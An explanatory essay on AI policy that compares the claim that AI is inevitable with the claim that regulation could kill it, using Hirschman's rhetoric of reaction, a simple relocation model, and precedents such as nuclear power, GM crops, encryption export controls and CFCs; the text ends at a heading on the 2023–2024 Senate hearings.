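# AI as unstoppable and AI as easily killed by regulation: two claims in the policy debate and the evidence on each

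## The two claims and when they contradict each other

AI policy consists of the laws, agency rules and international agreements that governments use to try to shape how companies build and use artificial intelligence. It became a major political subject after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Legislators have since proposed everything from labels on AI-generated images to bans on the most advanced systems. People arguing over these proposals repeatedly make two predictions about what rules can do to the technology.

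The *inevitability claim* is that AI, or some level of it, will arrive whatever governments do. The *fragility claim* is that rules, costs or delay could destroy AI development or drive it from a country.

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made a mild version of the inevitability claim on the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2025. The basic ideas for training neural networks, the programs behind today's AI, existed long before anyone could afford the computing power to exploit them. Dafoe argued that once that power became cheap, someone was very likely to discover how useful the ideas were, which gives the timing of such breakthroughs "a seeming inevitability".

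The blogger Scott Alexander made a version of the fragility claim when he wrote, "We designed our society for excellence at strangling innovation." He meant this, half in jest, as good news, because he saw AI as a problem that obstructive regulators might be able to solve. *On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) quotes the line with approval for the same reason.

An opponent of an AI bill can argue in one speech that the bill is pointless, because AI is coming anyway, and that it would kill the AI industry. Whether these claims contradict each other depends on what "AI" refers to in each, and an older literature on arguments against reform helps answer that question.

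### Hirschman's three objections

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman studied two hundred years of arguments against social reform and found that critics kept returning to the same few objections. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein sets these out with examples in *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022). The *futility thesis* is that a reform will change nothing, or in Hirschman's phrase fail to "make a dent". The *jeopardy thesis* is that a reform will endanger something valuable that people already have. The *perversity thesis* is that a reform will worsen the problem it addresses, as when critics blame welfare spending for creating poverty.

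Against an AI bill, the inevitability claim is a futility argument. The fragility claim is a jeopardy argument, with a national industry as the valuable thing. (The perversity version would be that a safety rule hands the field to less careful developers.)

Jeopardy arguments about technology are old. Sunstein quotes the French writer Gustave Le Bon, who thought that mechanical looms, steam power and railways would have been impossible, or would have required revolutions and massacres, if democracies had been as strong when they were introduced as they later became. Le Bon could not test this because the machines came before democracies had that power. The following century was a better test, and electricity, cars and aircraft spread quickly through countries with mass voting.

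Hirschman also noticed that the futility argument is hard to reconcile with the other two objections. A blog essay, *Thoughts on Albert O. Hirschman's The Rhetoric of Reaction (1991)* (2013), explains the conflict through his example of the welfare state. Charles Murray argued that benefits gave poor people reasons to stay out of work, which is a perversity argument. George Stigler argued that welfare money ends up with the middle class because it has the most votes, which is a futility argument. These arguments conflict because benefits can't do much to change how poor people behave if the money all goes to the middle class.

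The jeopardy argument contradicts the futility argument even more sharply. The political theorist Richard Shorten (2015), in *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, points out that a reform cannot logically be ineffectual and also endanger other ends. Hirschman still expected to hear both arguments in one debate, sometimes from one person. He thought futility would come first, followed by perversity or jeopardy once the reform had visible effects. Shorten objects that this makes the speakers too calculating, since people may sincerely hold inconsistent views. His objection seems right for AI policy too, where a lobbyist, a senator or a worried researcher who makes both claims may not have noticed that they conflict.

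Another reason people seldom argue from futility alone is that it doesn't justify opposition. The same blog essay gives a first-hand account of canvassing for Amnesty International, in which some men declined to sign a petition for a political prisoner because it couldn't make a difference. But if signing and not signing are equally futile, futility is no reason to refuse. Likewise, "AI is coming anyway" is no reason to vote against an AI bill unless the bill would also do some harm. The opponent therefore needs a second premise about harm, and the fragility claim is the obvious candidate.

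A reviewer for the conservative magazine Chronicles saw no contradiction in the welfare case, arguing that Murray and Stigler could both be right in practice because some of the money goes to middle-class administrators, while the payments that reach poor people are too small to lift them into the middle class. This reconciles the two claims, but only by weakening "all of the money" to "some of the money". Mises Review objected more broadly that unless a critic attacks a proposal's aims, almost any argument against it will fall under one of Hirschman's headings, so putting it under a heading does not refute it.

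Sunstein is much more sympathetic to Hirschman but reaches nearly the same practical conclusion. He thinks such objections often lack evidence but are occasionally correct, so they should be tested. His examples are nudges, policies that steer people without forbidding anything. Some have no measurable effect, and a few backfire. For instance, he reports an argument that automatically enrolling workers in a pension plan can lower total savings, because a low default contribution (3 per cent of pay) leads people to save less than they would have chosen to.

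He also warns that critics often say "futile" when they mean "modest". An anti-smoking measure that prevented 1,000 early deaths a year would barely reduce the roughly 480,000 deaths that smoking causes annually in the United States. It would still be worth about $10 billion a year at the $10 million that Sunstein assumes for a statistical life. An AI rule that delayed a dangerous capability by one year could look futile in the same way, and whether the delay mattered would depend on what people did with the year.

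### Both claims on both sides

It would be convenient if opponents of regulation made these claims and supporters answered them. In fact each claim turns up on both sides.

Borretti lists several groups who assume that AI is inevitable. Executives at AI companies conclude that they had better build the most advanced systems first and build them well. National-security officials conclude that their country has to win a race. Many people who work on AI safety conclude that safeguards must be ready in time, so they prepare for superhuman AI without trying to prevent it. "Rules are pointless" and "prepare now" can rest on the same forecast, since someone who thinks rules can't prevent AI may still think they can limit its harm.

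Hirschman would have recognised the second use too, since he also criticised progressives for overconfident habits such as believing that history is on their side. The Chronicles reviewer highlights another of these habits, arguing that only reform can avert an imminent disaster, and notes that this argument is sometimes true.

The fragility claim divides people in the same way. Someone who values the AI industry and thinks it delicate will oppose regulation, while someone who fears the industry can take the same premise as evidence that a halt is feasible. Borretti holds the second view. He argues that English-speaking countries already put builders of ordinary houses through long rounds of permission and consultation, so they can surely regulate people trying to build something godlike. He also thinks the leading AI companies have little political power to resist.

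People who like AI and want strict rules can use the claim that AI is fragile in a third way. They can argue that one disaster could turn the public against the whole industry, as happened to some extent with nuclear power, so rules that prevent the disaster protect the industry. They may agree completely with a lobbyist against the same rules about how fragile AI is, but disagree about whether the bigger threat is an accident or the expense, staffing and delay involved in complying with the rules.

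Safety advocates can contradict themselves as easily as lobbyists can. The claims "superintelligence is coming within ten years" and "governments can halt it" are consistent if the first means "on the present course", but contradictory if it means "whatever anyone does".

### A small model

Let *T* be the number of years until the world reaches some AI capability, and let *s* be one country's share of the work towards it. If the capability takes 100 units of work and the world does 10 a year, then *T* = 10. If the country does 6 of those 10, then *s* = 60 per cent.

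Now the country passes a rule that removes a fraction *c* of its domestic work. Some fraction *m* of the lost work moves abroad, or foreign rivals take it up, which comes to the same thing here. The world's pace falls only by the part that nobody replaces, *s* × *c* × (1 − *m*). The new arrival time is therefore

*T*′ = *T* / (1 − *s* × *c* × (1 − *m*))

and the country's new share is

*s*′ = *s* × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *s* × *c* × (1 − *m*)).

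| Effect of the rule | Years until the capability | Country's share |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 60% |
| Halves domestic work, all lost work moves | 10 | 30% |
| Halves domestic work, half the lost work moves | 11.8 | 35% |
| Halves domestic work, nothing moves | 14.3 | 43% |
| Ends domestic work, all of it moves | 10 | 0% |
| Ends domestic work, nothing moves | 25 | 0% |

"No rule changes *T*" and "this rule cuts *s*" can both be true, as they are in the rows where all the lost work moves. A speaker can even say, without contradiction, that a rule will wipe out AI development in the country and that the world will still get the capability on the same day. But if the country does any of the work and the rule removes any of it, *T* stays the same only when *m* equals 1. The speaker is therefore committed to the claim that all the lost work relocates, which is an empirical claim and could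 be false. Sunstein mentions a climate policy argument of the same form, that one nation's emissions cuts will do no good.

"Nothing can stop AI" and "this rule will stop AI" contradict each other if both are about the same thing. Very often, though, the first is about the whole world and the second is about one country, company or product. A listener who misses this difference hears either a contradiction or a decisive two-part objection to regulation.

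Even in the last row, where the country doing most of the work stops and nobody replaces any of it, the capability arrives after 25 years. One country's rule could stop the work everywhere only if that country were doing all of it. So the strongest fragility claim, that a single law could end AI altogether, requires either extreme concentration of the work or many governments acting together.

In the table, the rule delays the capability most when nothing moves, and the country also keeps more of its share (43 per cent, against 30). When everything moves, the country gives up the most and the rule causes no delay. A low *m* is therefore better both for people who want to slow AI down and for people who worry about losing a national lead, so the two groups might be expected to agree at least that *m* is the number to find out.

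Perversity is also consistent with this account. If rivals respond to the opening by doing more work than the country gave up, *m* exceeds 1 and the capability comes sooner. Alternatively, the date stays the same but the work happens under looser rules. A reader's comment under the blog essay on Hirschman gives a parallel from the politics of abortion. Critics of restrictions say that women will travel to nearby jurisdictions or find illegal providers, so the number of abortions won't fall, and also that unregulated providers will make abortion more dangerous. These claims are compatible because the number of abortions and the danger of each one are separate quantities.

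The model is crude because it assumes that a unit of work is equally easy to do anywhere and that the pace is constant. Frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) depend on specialised chips and a small group of experienced people, so *m* might start low and rise over the years as other countries caught up. AI systems that speed up research would change the pace.

Still, it suggests asking of any actual rule whether the activity carried on because the rule removed little of it, or whether it moved, slowed or stopped. A company's threat to leave a country is a forecast about *m*, and anyone can later check it against where the company's staff and computers went. The answer also depends on whether the activity is a single product, a firm, a national industry or the worldwide frontier, because the same rule can stop the product without affecting the frontier.

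### How soon is inevitable?

Unlike the model, claims of inevitability usually don't include a date, which is Borretti's main complaint. He is writing about artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, and he thinks people who call it "inevitable" shift between talking about the distant future and the present. Over a long enough period almost anything will happen, including human extinction. People accept that machines may outthink humans a million years from now, and then find they have agreed to build such machines today. He compares this to arguing that a person who will die someday might as well die now.

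Borretti makes the claim of inevitability more precise by calling an event "*n*-inevitable" if it will happen within *n* years no matter what. In the worked example, where a rule halves the country's work, the capability is 15-inevitable because it arrives after 14.3 years even if none of the lost work moves abroad. It is 12-inevitable only if at least 44 per cent of that work moves. This definition makes the claim specific enough to dispute, and Borretti denies that superintelligence is 10-inevitable.

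His main evidence is that AI development is concentrated. By his count there are in effect two frontier AI companies, both in one city. They spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance a little, hire from the same small pool of people, and have changed their methods in step. He asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" He argues that nuclear weapons once looked more inevitable than AI does, since Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them and even poor North Korea managed to build one.

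The count is somewhat low. It leaves out Google, where DeepMind builds the Gemini models, and Borretti himself says that China is in the race. But the general observation is hard to dismiss. In the model, it means that *s* is large for the United States and that a rule could reach most of the domestic work through a handful of firms. Concentration shows who would have to stop this year, but it doesn't settle *m*, because it leaves open how fast others would pick up the work. Dafoe's point about cheap computing matters here, because an experiment that only a giant company can afford today may later be within a university's budget. If so, concentration makes a halt more feasible for a time, but nobody knows for how long.

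Borretti also answers three other arguments for inevitability. The first is that China will not stop, and he replies that China's leaders have the same interest in survival. The second is that superintelligence is too valuable to leave unbuilt. He replies that societies have given up valuable technologies out of caution before, and that humans would lose control of superintelligence and so would not collect the benefits. The point about losing control will not persuade an executive who expects to keep it. The third argument is that history points towards superintelligence. He replies that the same trend lines point equally well to several futures that exclude one another, such as humans uploading their minds. That seems a fair answer to claims about destiny, but it doesn't address arguments based on a specific mechanism.

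### Competition as the mechanism

Dafoe's doctoral work in the early 2010s was on *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. Earlier writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul had described technology almost as a force with a will. Later historians and sociologists, the social constructivists, looked for this force in detailed case studies and found only people making decisions, with many dead ends along the way. Scholars came to use "determinist" as a criticism of each other's work.

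Dafoe thinks both sides saw something real at different scales. People make choices up close, but patterns that nobody chose appear over centuries, and he explains those patterns by competition. Critics of determinism often argue that technology opens a door but forces nobody through it. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through." Groups can ignore a new technology until one of them uses it to gain an advantage. The others then adopt it or lose resources to that group.

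Dafoe's best example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. He says the government brought everyone who could make firearms to one place and paid them not to make any, until the country had lost the skill. This held for roughly two centuries. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and within a few decades Japan had industrialized along Western lines. Japan had a real choice about whether to keep making firearms, but only while stronger countries left it alone.

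Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* supports the general mechanism. It argues that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of technology, because they fear attack or coercion by countries that have it.

Japan cut its own *s* for firearms to nothing while the rest of the world went on improving them, which is the table's fifth row with guns in place of AI. The case is therefore strong evidence that one country cannot opt out forever while others go ahead, but much weaker evidence that nobody can stop. Perry's ships forced Japan to catch up with technology that already existed, and Milner and Solstad likewise stress that states mostly adopt technology invented abroad. If the few leaders in a field all held back, no outside power would have better technology with which to force the others to catch up. Japan's delay also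 lasted two hundred years, which is long by the standards of any current AI proposal.

Dafoe concedes that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, but says warnings about falling behind an adversary still carry weight in domestic politics. Leaders who believe a race is unavoidable will run it, and an outside observer will then find it difficult to tell from the evidence whether competition or the belief in it drove them.

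Constructivists raise the related worry that describing advanced AI as inevitable deprives citizens of the chance to imagine something else. Dafoe answers that people who want to shape history need an accurate picture of where their efforts will have lasting results, and that with a naive picture they will waste effort where the system will counteract them. This is a good answer if the picture is accurate, but it doesn't help us decide whether it is, and that still depends on *m*.

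### AI as normal technology

So far, both claims have treated AI as something that arrives on a certain date and changes everything. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject that picture in *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" as a description of current systems, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat the technology. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

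Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating invention from innovation and diffusion. In slides on the paper, Narayanan uses software as an example. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are an invention, and a code editor built on them is a product, which counts as innovation. Diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and continues as people change their habits to suit what it allows. Each stage moves at its own pace. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that where mistakes are costly, adoption lags decades behind technical capability because institutions, organisations and regulators limit its speed.

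If that is right, neither claim describes the situation well, because there is no single date *T* for rules to shift. A hospital regulator can delay the use of AI in diagnosis for years without changing the date of any invention, and nobody would call this killing AI. Societies have usually adopted powerful technologies at the speed their institutions allowed.

The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that although impacts may come gradually, at least at first, it does not follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection has some force, because gradual early impacts are compatible with many later outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also dates from April 2025, and capabilities have advanced very fast since then. Their claim about diffusion could hold even if invention is rapid, but it would be harder to defend if AI systems began to do the work of adoption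 themselves.

They favour resilience, meaning a general ability to withstand harm, and warn that drastic interventions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. This is a conditional version of what Hirschman called the perversity argument. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell notes that it does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes or the displacement of workers. Such laws mostly govern how people use AI, while limits on training govern who builds it. Whether an activity stopped, slowed, moved or carried on is therefore a separate question for building and for use.

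## Nuclear power, GM crops and other technologies that rules slowed or failed to slow

Nuclear power is often cited as a precedent in the debate over both claims. The policy writer Pethokoukis, in *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI*, points to the lack of reactors under construction in the United States to show what regulators could do to AI. People who want to halt dangerous AI cite the same industry as proof that a society can turn down a valuable technology. Both arguments assume that rules stopped the reactors, an assumption analysts have disputed for more than forty years.

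### Orders, costs and delays

The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* reports that American utilities ordered 7 reactors in 1965, 29 in 1967 and 42 in 1973. Orders fell to 28 in 1974 and 4 in 1975, and after 1978 they stopped for about thirty years. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The 2011 edition counts 259 orders in all. By then 104 of those reactors were operable and 28 had shut down, so nearly half had never entered service.

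But work on the older orders continued, and the number of operable reactors rose from 42 in 1973 to a peak of 112 in 1990. Judged only by its operating plants, the industry would have seemed to be growing for more than a decade after new orders stopped.

The rules changed a great deal in the same period. In 1971 a federal court made the Atomic Energy Commission review the environmental effects of each plant. Congress then split up the commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry, and a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in 1975. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that year led to new fire-protection rules, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 led to many more rules.

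The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* covers 75 reactors that utilities began between 1966 and 1977. The averages below are in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity. They are "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would cost if builders could finish it in one night and pay no interest. (Eight of the later reactors were only about 90 per cent complete, so their figures are partly estimates.)

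| Construction began | Cost forecast at the start | Final cost | Build time forecast at the start | Final build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $298 | $623 | 52 months | 91 months |
| 1968–69 | $361 | $1,062 | 55 months | 107 months |
| 1970–71 | $404 | $1,407 | 59 months | 132 months |
| 1972–73 | $594 | $1,891 | 65 months | 131 months |
| 1974–75 | $615 | $2,346 | 68 months | 132 months |
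| 1976–77 | $794 | $2,132 | 74 months | 112 months |

Including financing, the cost rose from about $700 per kilowatt for the earliest group to about $3,100 for reactors begun in 1974–75. Costs were already climbing steeply for reactors begun in 1968, well before the NRC existed, although many of those reactors were still unfinished when the new rules took effect.

### How much of the rise came from rules

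Interest rates explain only part of this increase. The Energy Information Administration attributed about 75 per cent of it to the extra land, labour, materials and equipment that went into each plant, and the rest to financing charges, rising prices and longer schedules. Inflation was so high that the real interest rate on construction loans was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. Rates rose sharply after that, which made the unfinished plants more expensive.

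The agency could not separate how much of the increase in labour and material per plant came from regulation and how much from poor management. But it found that utilities that managed their own construction had real costs about 35 per cent lower than those that hired outside managers. Both kinds of utility answered to the same regulator, which suggests that management mattered a great deal.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72 per cent of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and administration. The paper also modelled the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in. Direct interference by safety personnel on site accounted for about 30 per cent of the growth in that cost from 1976 to 2017.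 This figure probably understates the cost of safety rules, because safety also motivated redesigns and the rules may have damaged morale. The building is also only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost. But the same paper cites interviews indicating that skilled workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and clashing schedules.

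The best evidence against the regulators concerns rules that changed during reactor construction. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) argues that the escalation in American construction costs was a policy choice, because some other countries avoided it. It relies on *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which collected costs for 349 reactors. American reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and finished afterwards had median overnight costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Overnight costs exclude interest, so the difference reflects physical rework and redesign.

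Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accuse Lovering and colleagues of choosing data selectively and object to their reliance on overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. The second objection seems right if the question is what a utility had to pay. But it doesn't rule out regulation as a cause of higher costs, because a rule that delays a project also adds to the interest.

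None of this explains why orders collapsed in 1974 and 1975, before most of the overruns were visible. Utilities had planned for electricity demand to keep growing by about 7 per cent a year, but growth slowed after the 1973 oil shock. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (GAO, 1980), a report by Congress's auditors, covered power plants of every type and listed slower demand growth, trouble raising money, a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system, doubts about nuclear power's acceptability, and shortages of materials and skilled workers. The first two affected coal plants too, so reactor rules can't have been the whole problem.

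Popular accounts blame the 1979 Three Mile Island accident for more of the decline in American nuclear construction than its timing supports. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, compared the United States with a weighted blend of other countries and estimated that it would have about 200 more reactors today without the accident. They note that utilities abandoned 32 reactors in mid-construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with 3 before the accident. But the last reactor order and 40 per cent of all cancellations came before the accident. Their method would also attribute to the accident the effects of anything else that hit American utilities unusually hard in those years.

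Rules made American reactors considerably more expensive, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold rise in construction costs to safety oversight, which goes well beyond what the Energy Information Administration could establish. Free-market critics don't all blame the regulator first. The free-market think tank AIER (2026) argues that government subsidies encouraged too many designs and too-rapid growth in plant size during the 1960s, which contributed to the failures of the 1970s.

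Germany and Italy are clearer cases because political decisions, rather than costs, explain why their nuclear plants closed. Jeffrey Heninger describes both in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country shut its four plants by 1990. Germany decided on its phase-out after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed its last reactors in April 2023.

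### If rules stopped it, it was not inevitable

If the harshest account of the NRC is correct, and its rules alone ended reactor construction in the United States, then that construction was not inevitable. The more completely regulation stopped nuclear power, the more the case supports the fragility claim and weakens the inevitability claim. A speaker who cites reactors to show that a law could kill American AI therefore can't also claim that no law could stop it.

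Some people who favour AI accept this. *The Enemies of Progress* calls the NRC a de facto ban on nuclear energy that lasted fifty years. It also attacks the "theory of inevitability" about AI, arguing that believers get lazy and neglect both research and politics. Pethokoukis ends by hoping that AI will progress much faster than regulators do, which is also consistent, since it implies that rules could stop AI if they arrived in time.

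The two claims can also both be true if AI is stoppable in one country but not in the world, as in the last section's model. Nuclear power fits this pattern well. American reactor construction has nearly stopped, while France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors and China has been building them quickly.

Other countries' reactors put little pressure on the United States to resume building them. Heninger estimates that moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear power, under better rules, would save $16 billion a year in direct costs, or 4 per cent of the roughly $400 billion Americans spend on electricity each year. His estimates of deaths from air pollution are a much stronger argument for the switch, but those deaths don't raise electricity bills. A country can forgo a 4 per cent saving on electricity for decades without a rival overtaking it. If Dafoe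 is right that competition drives adoption, nuclear power was an easy technology to refuse, and AI might be much harder.

Reactors had also been invented decades before the orders stopped, so the case is mostly about use. Heninger's colleagues at AI Impacts argue that invention and use are connected, because an industry that builds fewer plants learns less about building them cheaply. The American record makes this less certain. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of installed capacity, and that the first plant was the cheapest for three of the four standard designs they examined.

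The refusal has not been final either. In May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) objects that governments are now loosening nuclear safety rules to power AI.

### GM crops, cloning and edited embryos

The difference between use and production is even clearer for genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, while several member governments demanded stricter rules. In 2006, the United States, Canada and Argentina won a World Trade Organization case against the delay. The ruling changed little on European farms, which still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain.

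Cultivation of GM crops nearly stopped in Europe, but elsewhere the area planted with them grew from less than 2 million hectares in 1996 to about 190 million in 2019. European livestock still eat GM soy shipped from the Americas. Some of the research left Europe. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant-science business to North Carolina because too few Europeans would accept the products. The predictions that European rules would drive the industry away and that they wouldn't stop GM crops were both largely right.

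Relocation was easy because seeds, soybeans and scientists all travel. There is much less sign of relocation in human cloning. Scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Almost thirty years later, nobody has shown convincingly that they have cloned a person, although animal cloning has become a business. Germline editing, which changes the genes of embryos in ways that children would inherit, has a similar history, with one known breach. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

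Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) argues that genetic changes to humans could make a country more competitive, yet countries barely pursue them, even without explicit coordination. This slightly overstates the lack of coordination, since a European convention opened for signature in 1997 forbids inheritable changes to the genome. But China never joined that convention, and it still imprisoned He Jiankui, who had edited the genomes of human embryos.

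There may have been little temptation to break bans on human cloning and embryo editing. Few people want a clone, and parents who hope to avoid passing on an inherited disease can often test embryos instead of editing them. A ban is much easier to keep when a legal substitute meets most of the demand.

### Encryption, where the rules failed

The United States tried and failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners during the 1990s. The government classed encryption software as a munition and generally limited exports to products with short keys, commonly 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. The 128-bit keys available to American customers therefore had 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values as 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French student used idle computers to break a message protected by the export version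 of Netscape's web browser in about eight days.

Meanwhile, strong encryption kept spreading abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared in other countries. Federal authorities investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters also printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules treated books differently from software, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into working code. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government lifted most of the export limits in January 2000.

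The industry had warned that the limits would let foreign firms take over the market. Foreign competitors appeared, but American companies continued to dominate software. The limits also left millions of ordinary users with weak encryption for years. Programmers kept the old export-grade settings in much software, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit them.

The controls failed because a single copy of a program was enough to spread it. An *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is similar to PGP because no export rule can recall it after its release. Training a new frontier model is more like building a reactor. It requires a large, visible site and equipment from a few suppliers, so a regulator at least knows where to look.

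### Lists of restrained technologies

Single cases can't show how common restraint is, so some researchers have made lists. Grace lists technologies that she guesses are very valuable and that people have slowed drastically out of concern for safety or ethics. Her list includes nuclear power, GM foods, cloning, human gene editing, fracking, geoengineering, recreational drugs and large parts of medical research. She concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". She also gives penicillin as an example of delay without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

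*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog article by AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, concentrates on technologies with strategic value. Its cases include radiological "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet version of the internet, and most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. Elsewhere Maas says he has collected about 160 candidate cases, and that many need much more analysis.

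One objection to such lists is that their compilers looked for cases of restraint, so the lists can't show what fraction of the technologies people wanted were restrained. Maas argues that the lists instead undercount restraint, because projects that nobody built leave few records and later observers tend to assume they would never have worked. Both biases are probably real, and neither author estimates that fraction. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* has only three fully investigated cases and another eleven that are merely plausible.

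The causes of these declines are also uncertain. Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine and wanted to go touring, but the cars' short battery range seems a likelier explanation. Airships are on the AI Impacts list, though aeroplanes would have displaced most of them even without safety concerns. If a technology lost to a better one, its disappearance is poor evidence that societies can refuse technologies they want.

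A further objection is that commercial pressure was weaker in these cases than it is for AI. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own conclusions. The public would have gained most of the benefit from more reactors or faster vaccine trials, and the companies involved could have captured only part of it, whereas AI companies expect to sell what they build. Maas similarly concedes that restraint was easier when a project would take a long time, might not succeed and would produce nothing profitable before completion, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he found these features absent or weaker in AI. The first applies even less now, because today's models earn money at every step.

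Many of these cases are delays, which readers may mistake for prevention. Maas's list includes the flying shuttle, which weavers went without for thousands of years and then adopted, and the Tokugawa limits on firearms, which ended. Such cases are evidence only against claims that a technology is inevitable by a particular date. Grace complains that people treat any delay short of forever as no delay at all, which is the confusion between "modest" and "futile" that Sunstein described.

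### Forecasts of ruin

Industries often predict disaster when a government proposes to regulate them. These predictions are jeopardy arguments in Hirschman's sense, and some include a date. In 1970 Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned that the new Clean Air Act could end American car production after 1 January 1975. Carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most of their 1975 models and stayed in business. However, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had given them an extra year to meet the full standard, so their survival is imperfect evidence that the warning was wrong. A forecast of ruin can fail partly because officials believed it and softened the rule.

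*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) is the best-known systematic comparison of regulatory cost forecasts with later estimates. It covers 28 rules, mostly American ones on the environment and workplace safety, whose direct costs were estimated both before and after they took effect. It counts a forecast as accurate if it fell within 25 per cent of the later estimate. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3.

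Two facts complicate using this as evidence that people exaggerate compliance costs. The forecasts came mainly from the regulating agencies, which had no obvious reason to make their own rules look expensive. Also, agencies often overestimated how much pollution a rule would remove or how many firms would comply, so much of the error in total cost arose because the rules did less than expected. Forecasts of cost per unit, such as dollars per tonne of pollution, were too low about as often as they were too high. The exception was rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, where forecasts of unit cost were consistently too high because firms found cheaper methods that nobody had anticipated.

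Later reviews found a weaker pattern. In 2005, the White House budget office published a comparison of 47 federal rules. Agencies had overestimated the cost of 16 and underestimated the cost of 12, and they had overestimated benefits more often than costs.

Industry's cost forecasts seem to have been less accurate. *Falling Prices* (Hodges, 1997) covers a dozen cases of environmental and workplace rules. In all but one, the early estimate was at least double the later one. Hodges wrote it for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to trade unions. He chose cases that had become well known, so they show that large exaggerations happen but not how often.

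One of his cases is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging gases used in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans. Producers argued for more than a decade that there were no adequate substitutes and that strict limits would do great economic harm. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production. In 1988, the estimated cost of halving production by 1998 was $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 the goal had become a complete phase-out by 1996, and the estimated cost had fallen 31 per cent, to $2.45 per kilogram.

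Some companies that used CFCs also saved money by giving them up. Electronics companies had used CFCs to clean circuit boards, and some found they could change the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. The Canadian company Nortel reported that it spent about $1 million on the change and saved about $4 million. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, went on to sell replacements. The rules ended CFCs, so the fragility claim was true of the product, but DuPont and refrigeration both survived.

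Cost forecasts for nuclear power erred in the opposite direction. The utilities in the earlier table wanted to build, and their initial forecasts were between a quarter and a half of the final cost. Forecasts seem to err in whichever direction helps the forecaster, which is a reason to be sceptical of an AI company's estimates of both what a law would cost it and what its next data centre will cost.

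Comparisons like these measure what firms spent on complying, so they miss firms that left the market and products that nobody launched. No reactors were ordered in the United States in the 1980s, for example, so a study of what the NRC's rules cost the builders of reactors ordered in that decade would put the cost at zero.

The best-known attempts to estimate such losses come from medicine. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after Congress required companies in 1962 to prove that their drugs worked. Critics replied that the fall had started earlier and that some of the missing drugs would have been useless ones that the law was meant to block. In a starker example from Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s. She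 says the bacterium kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. No company spent much on compliance for those vaccines, and nobody knows how many of them would have worked.

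## The US Senate hearings on AI, 2023–2024

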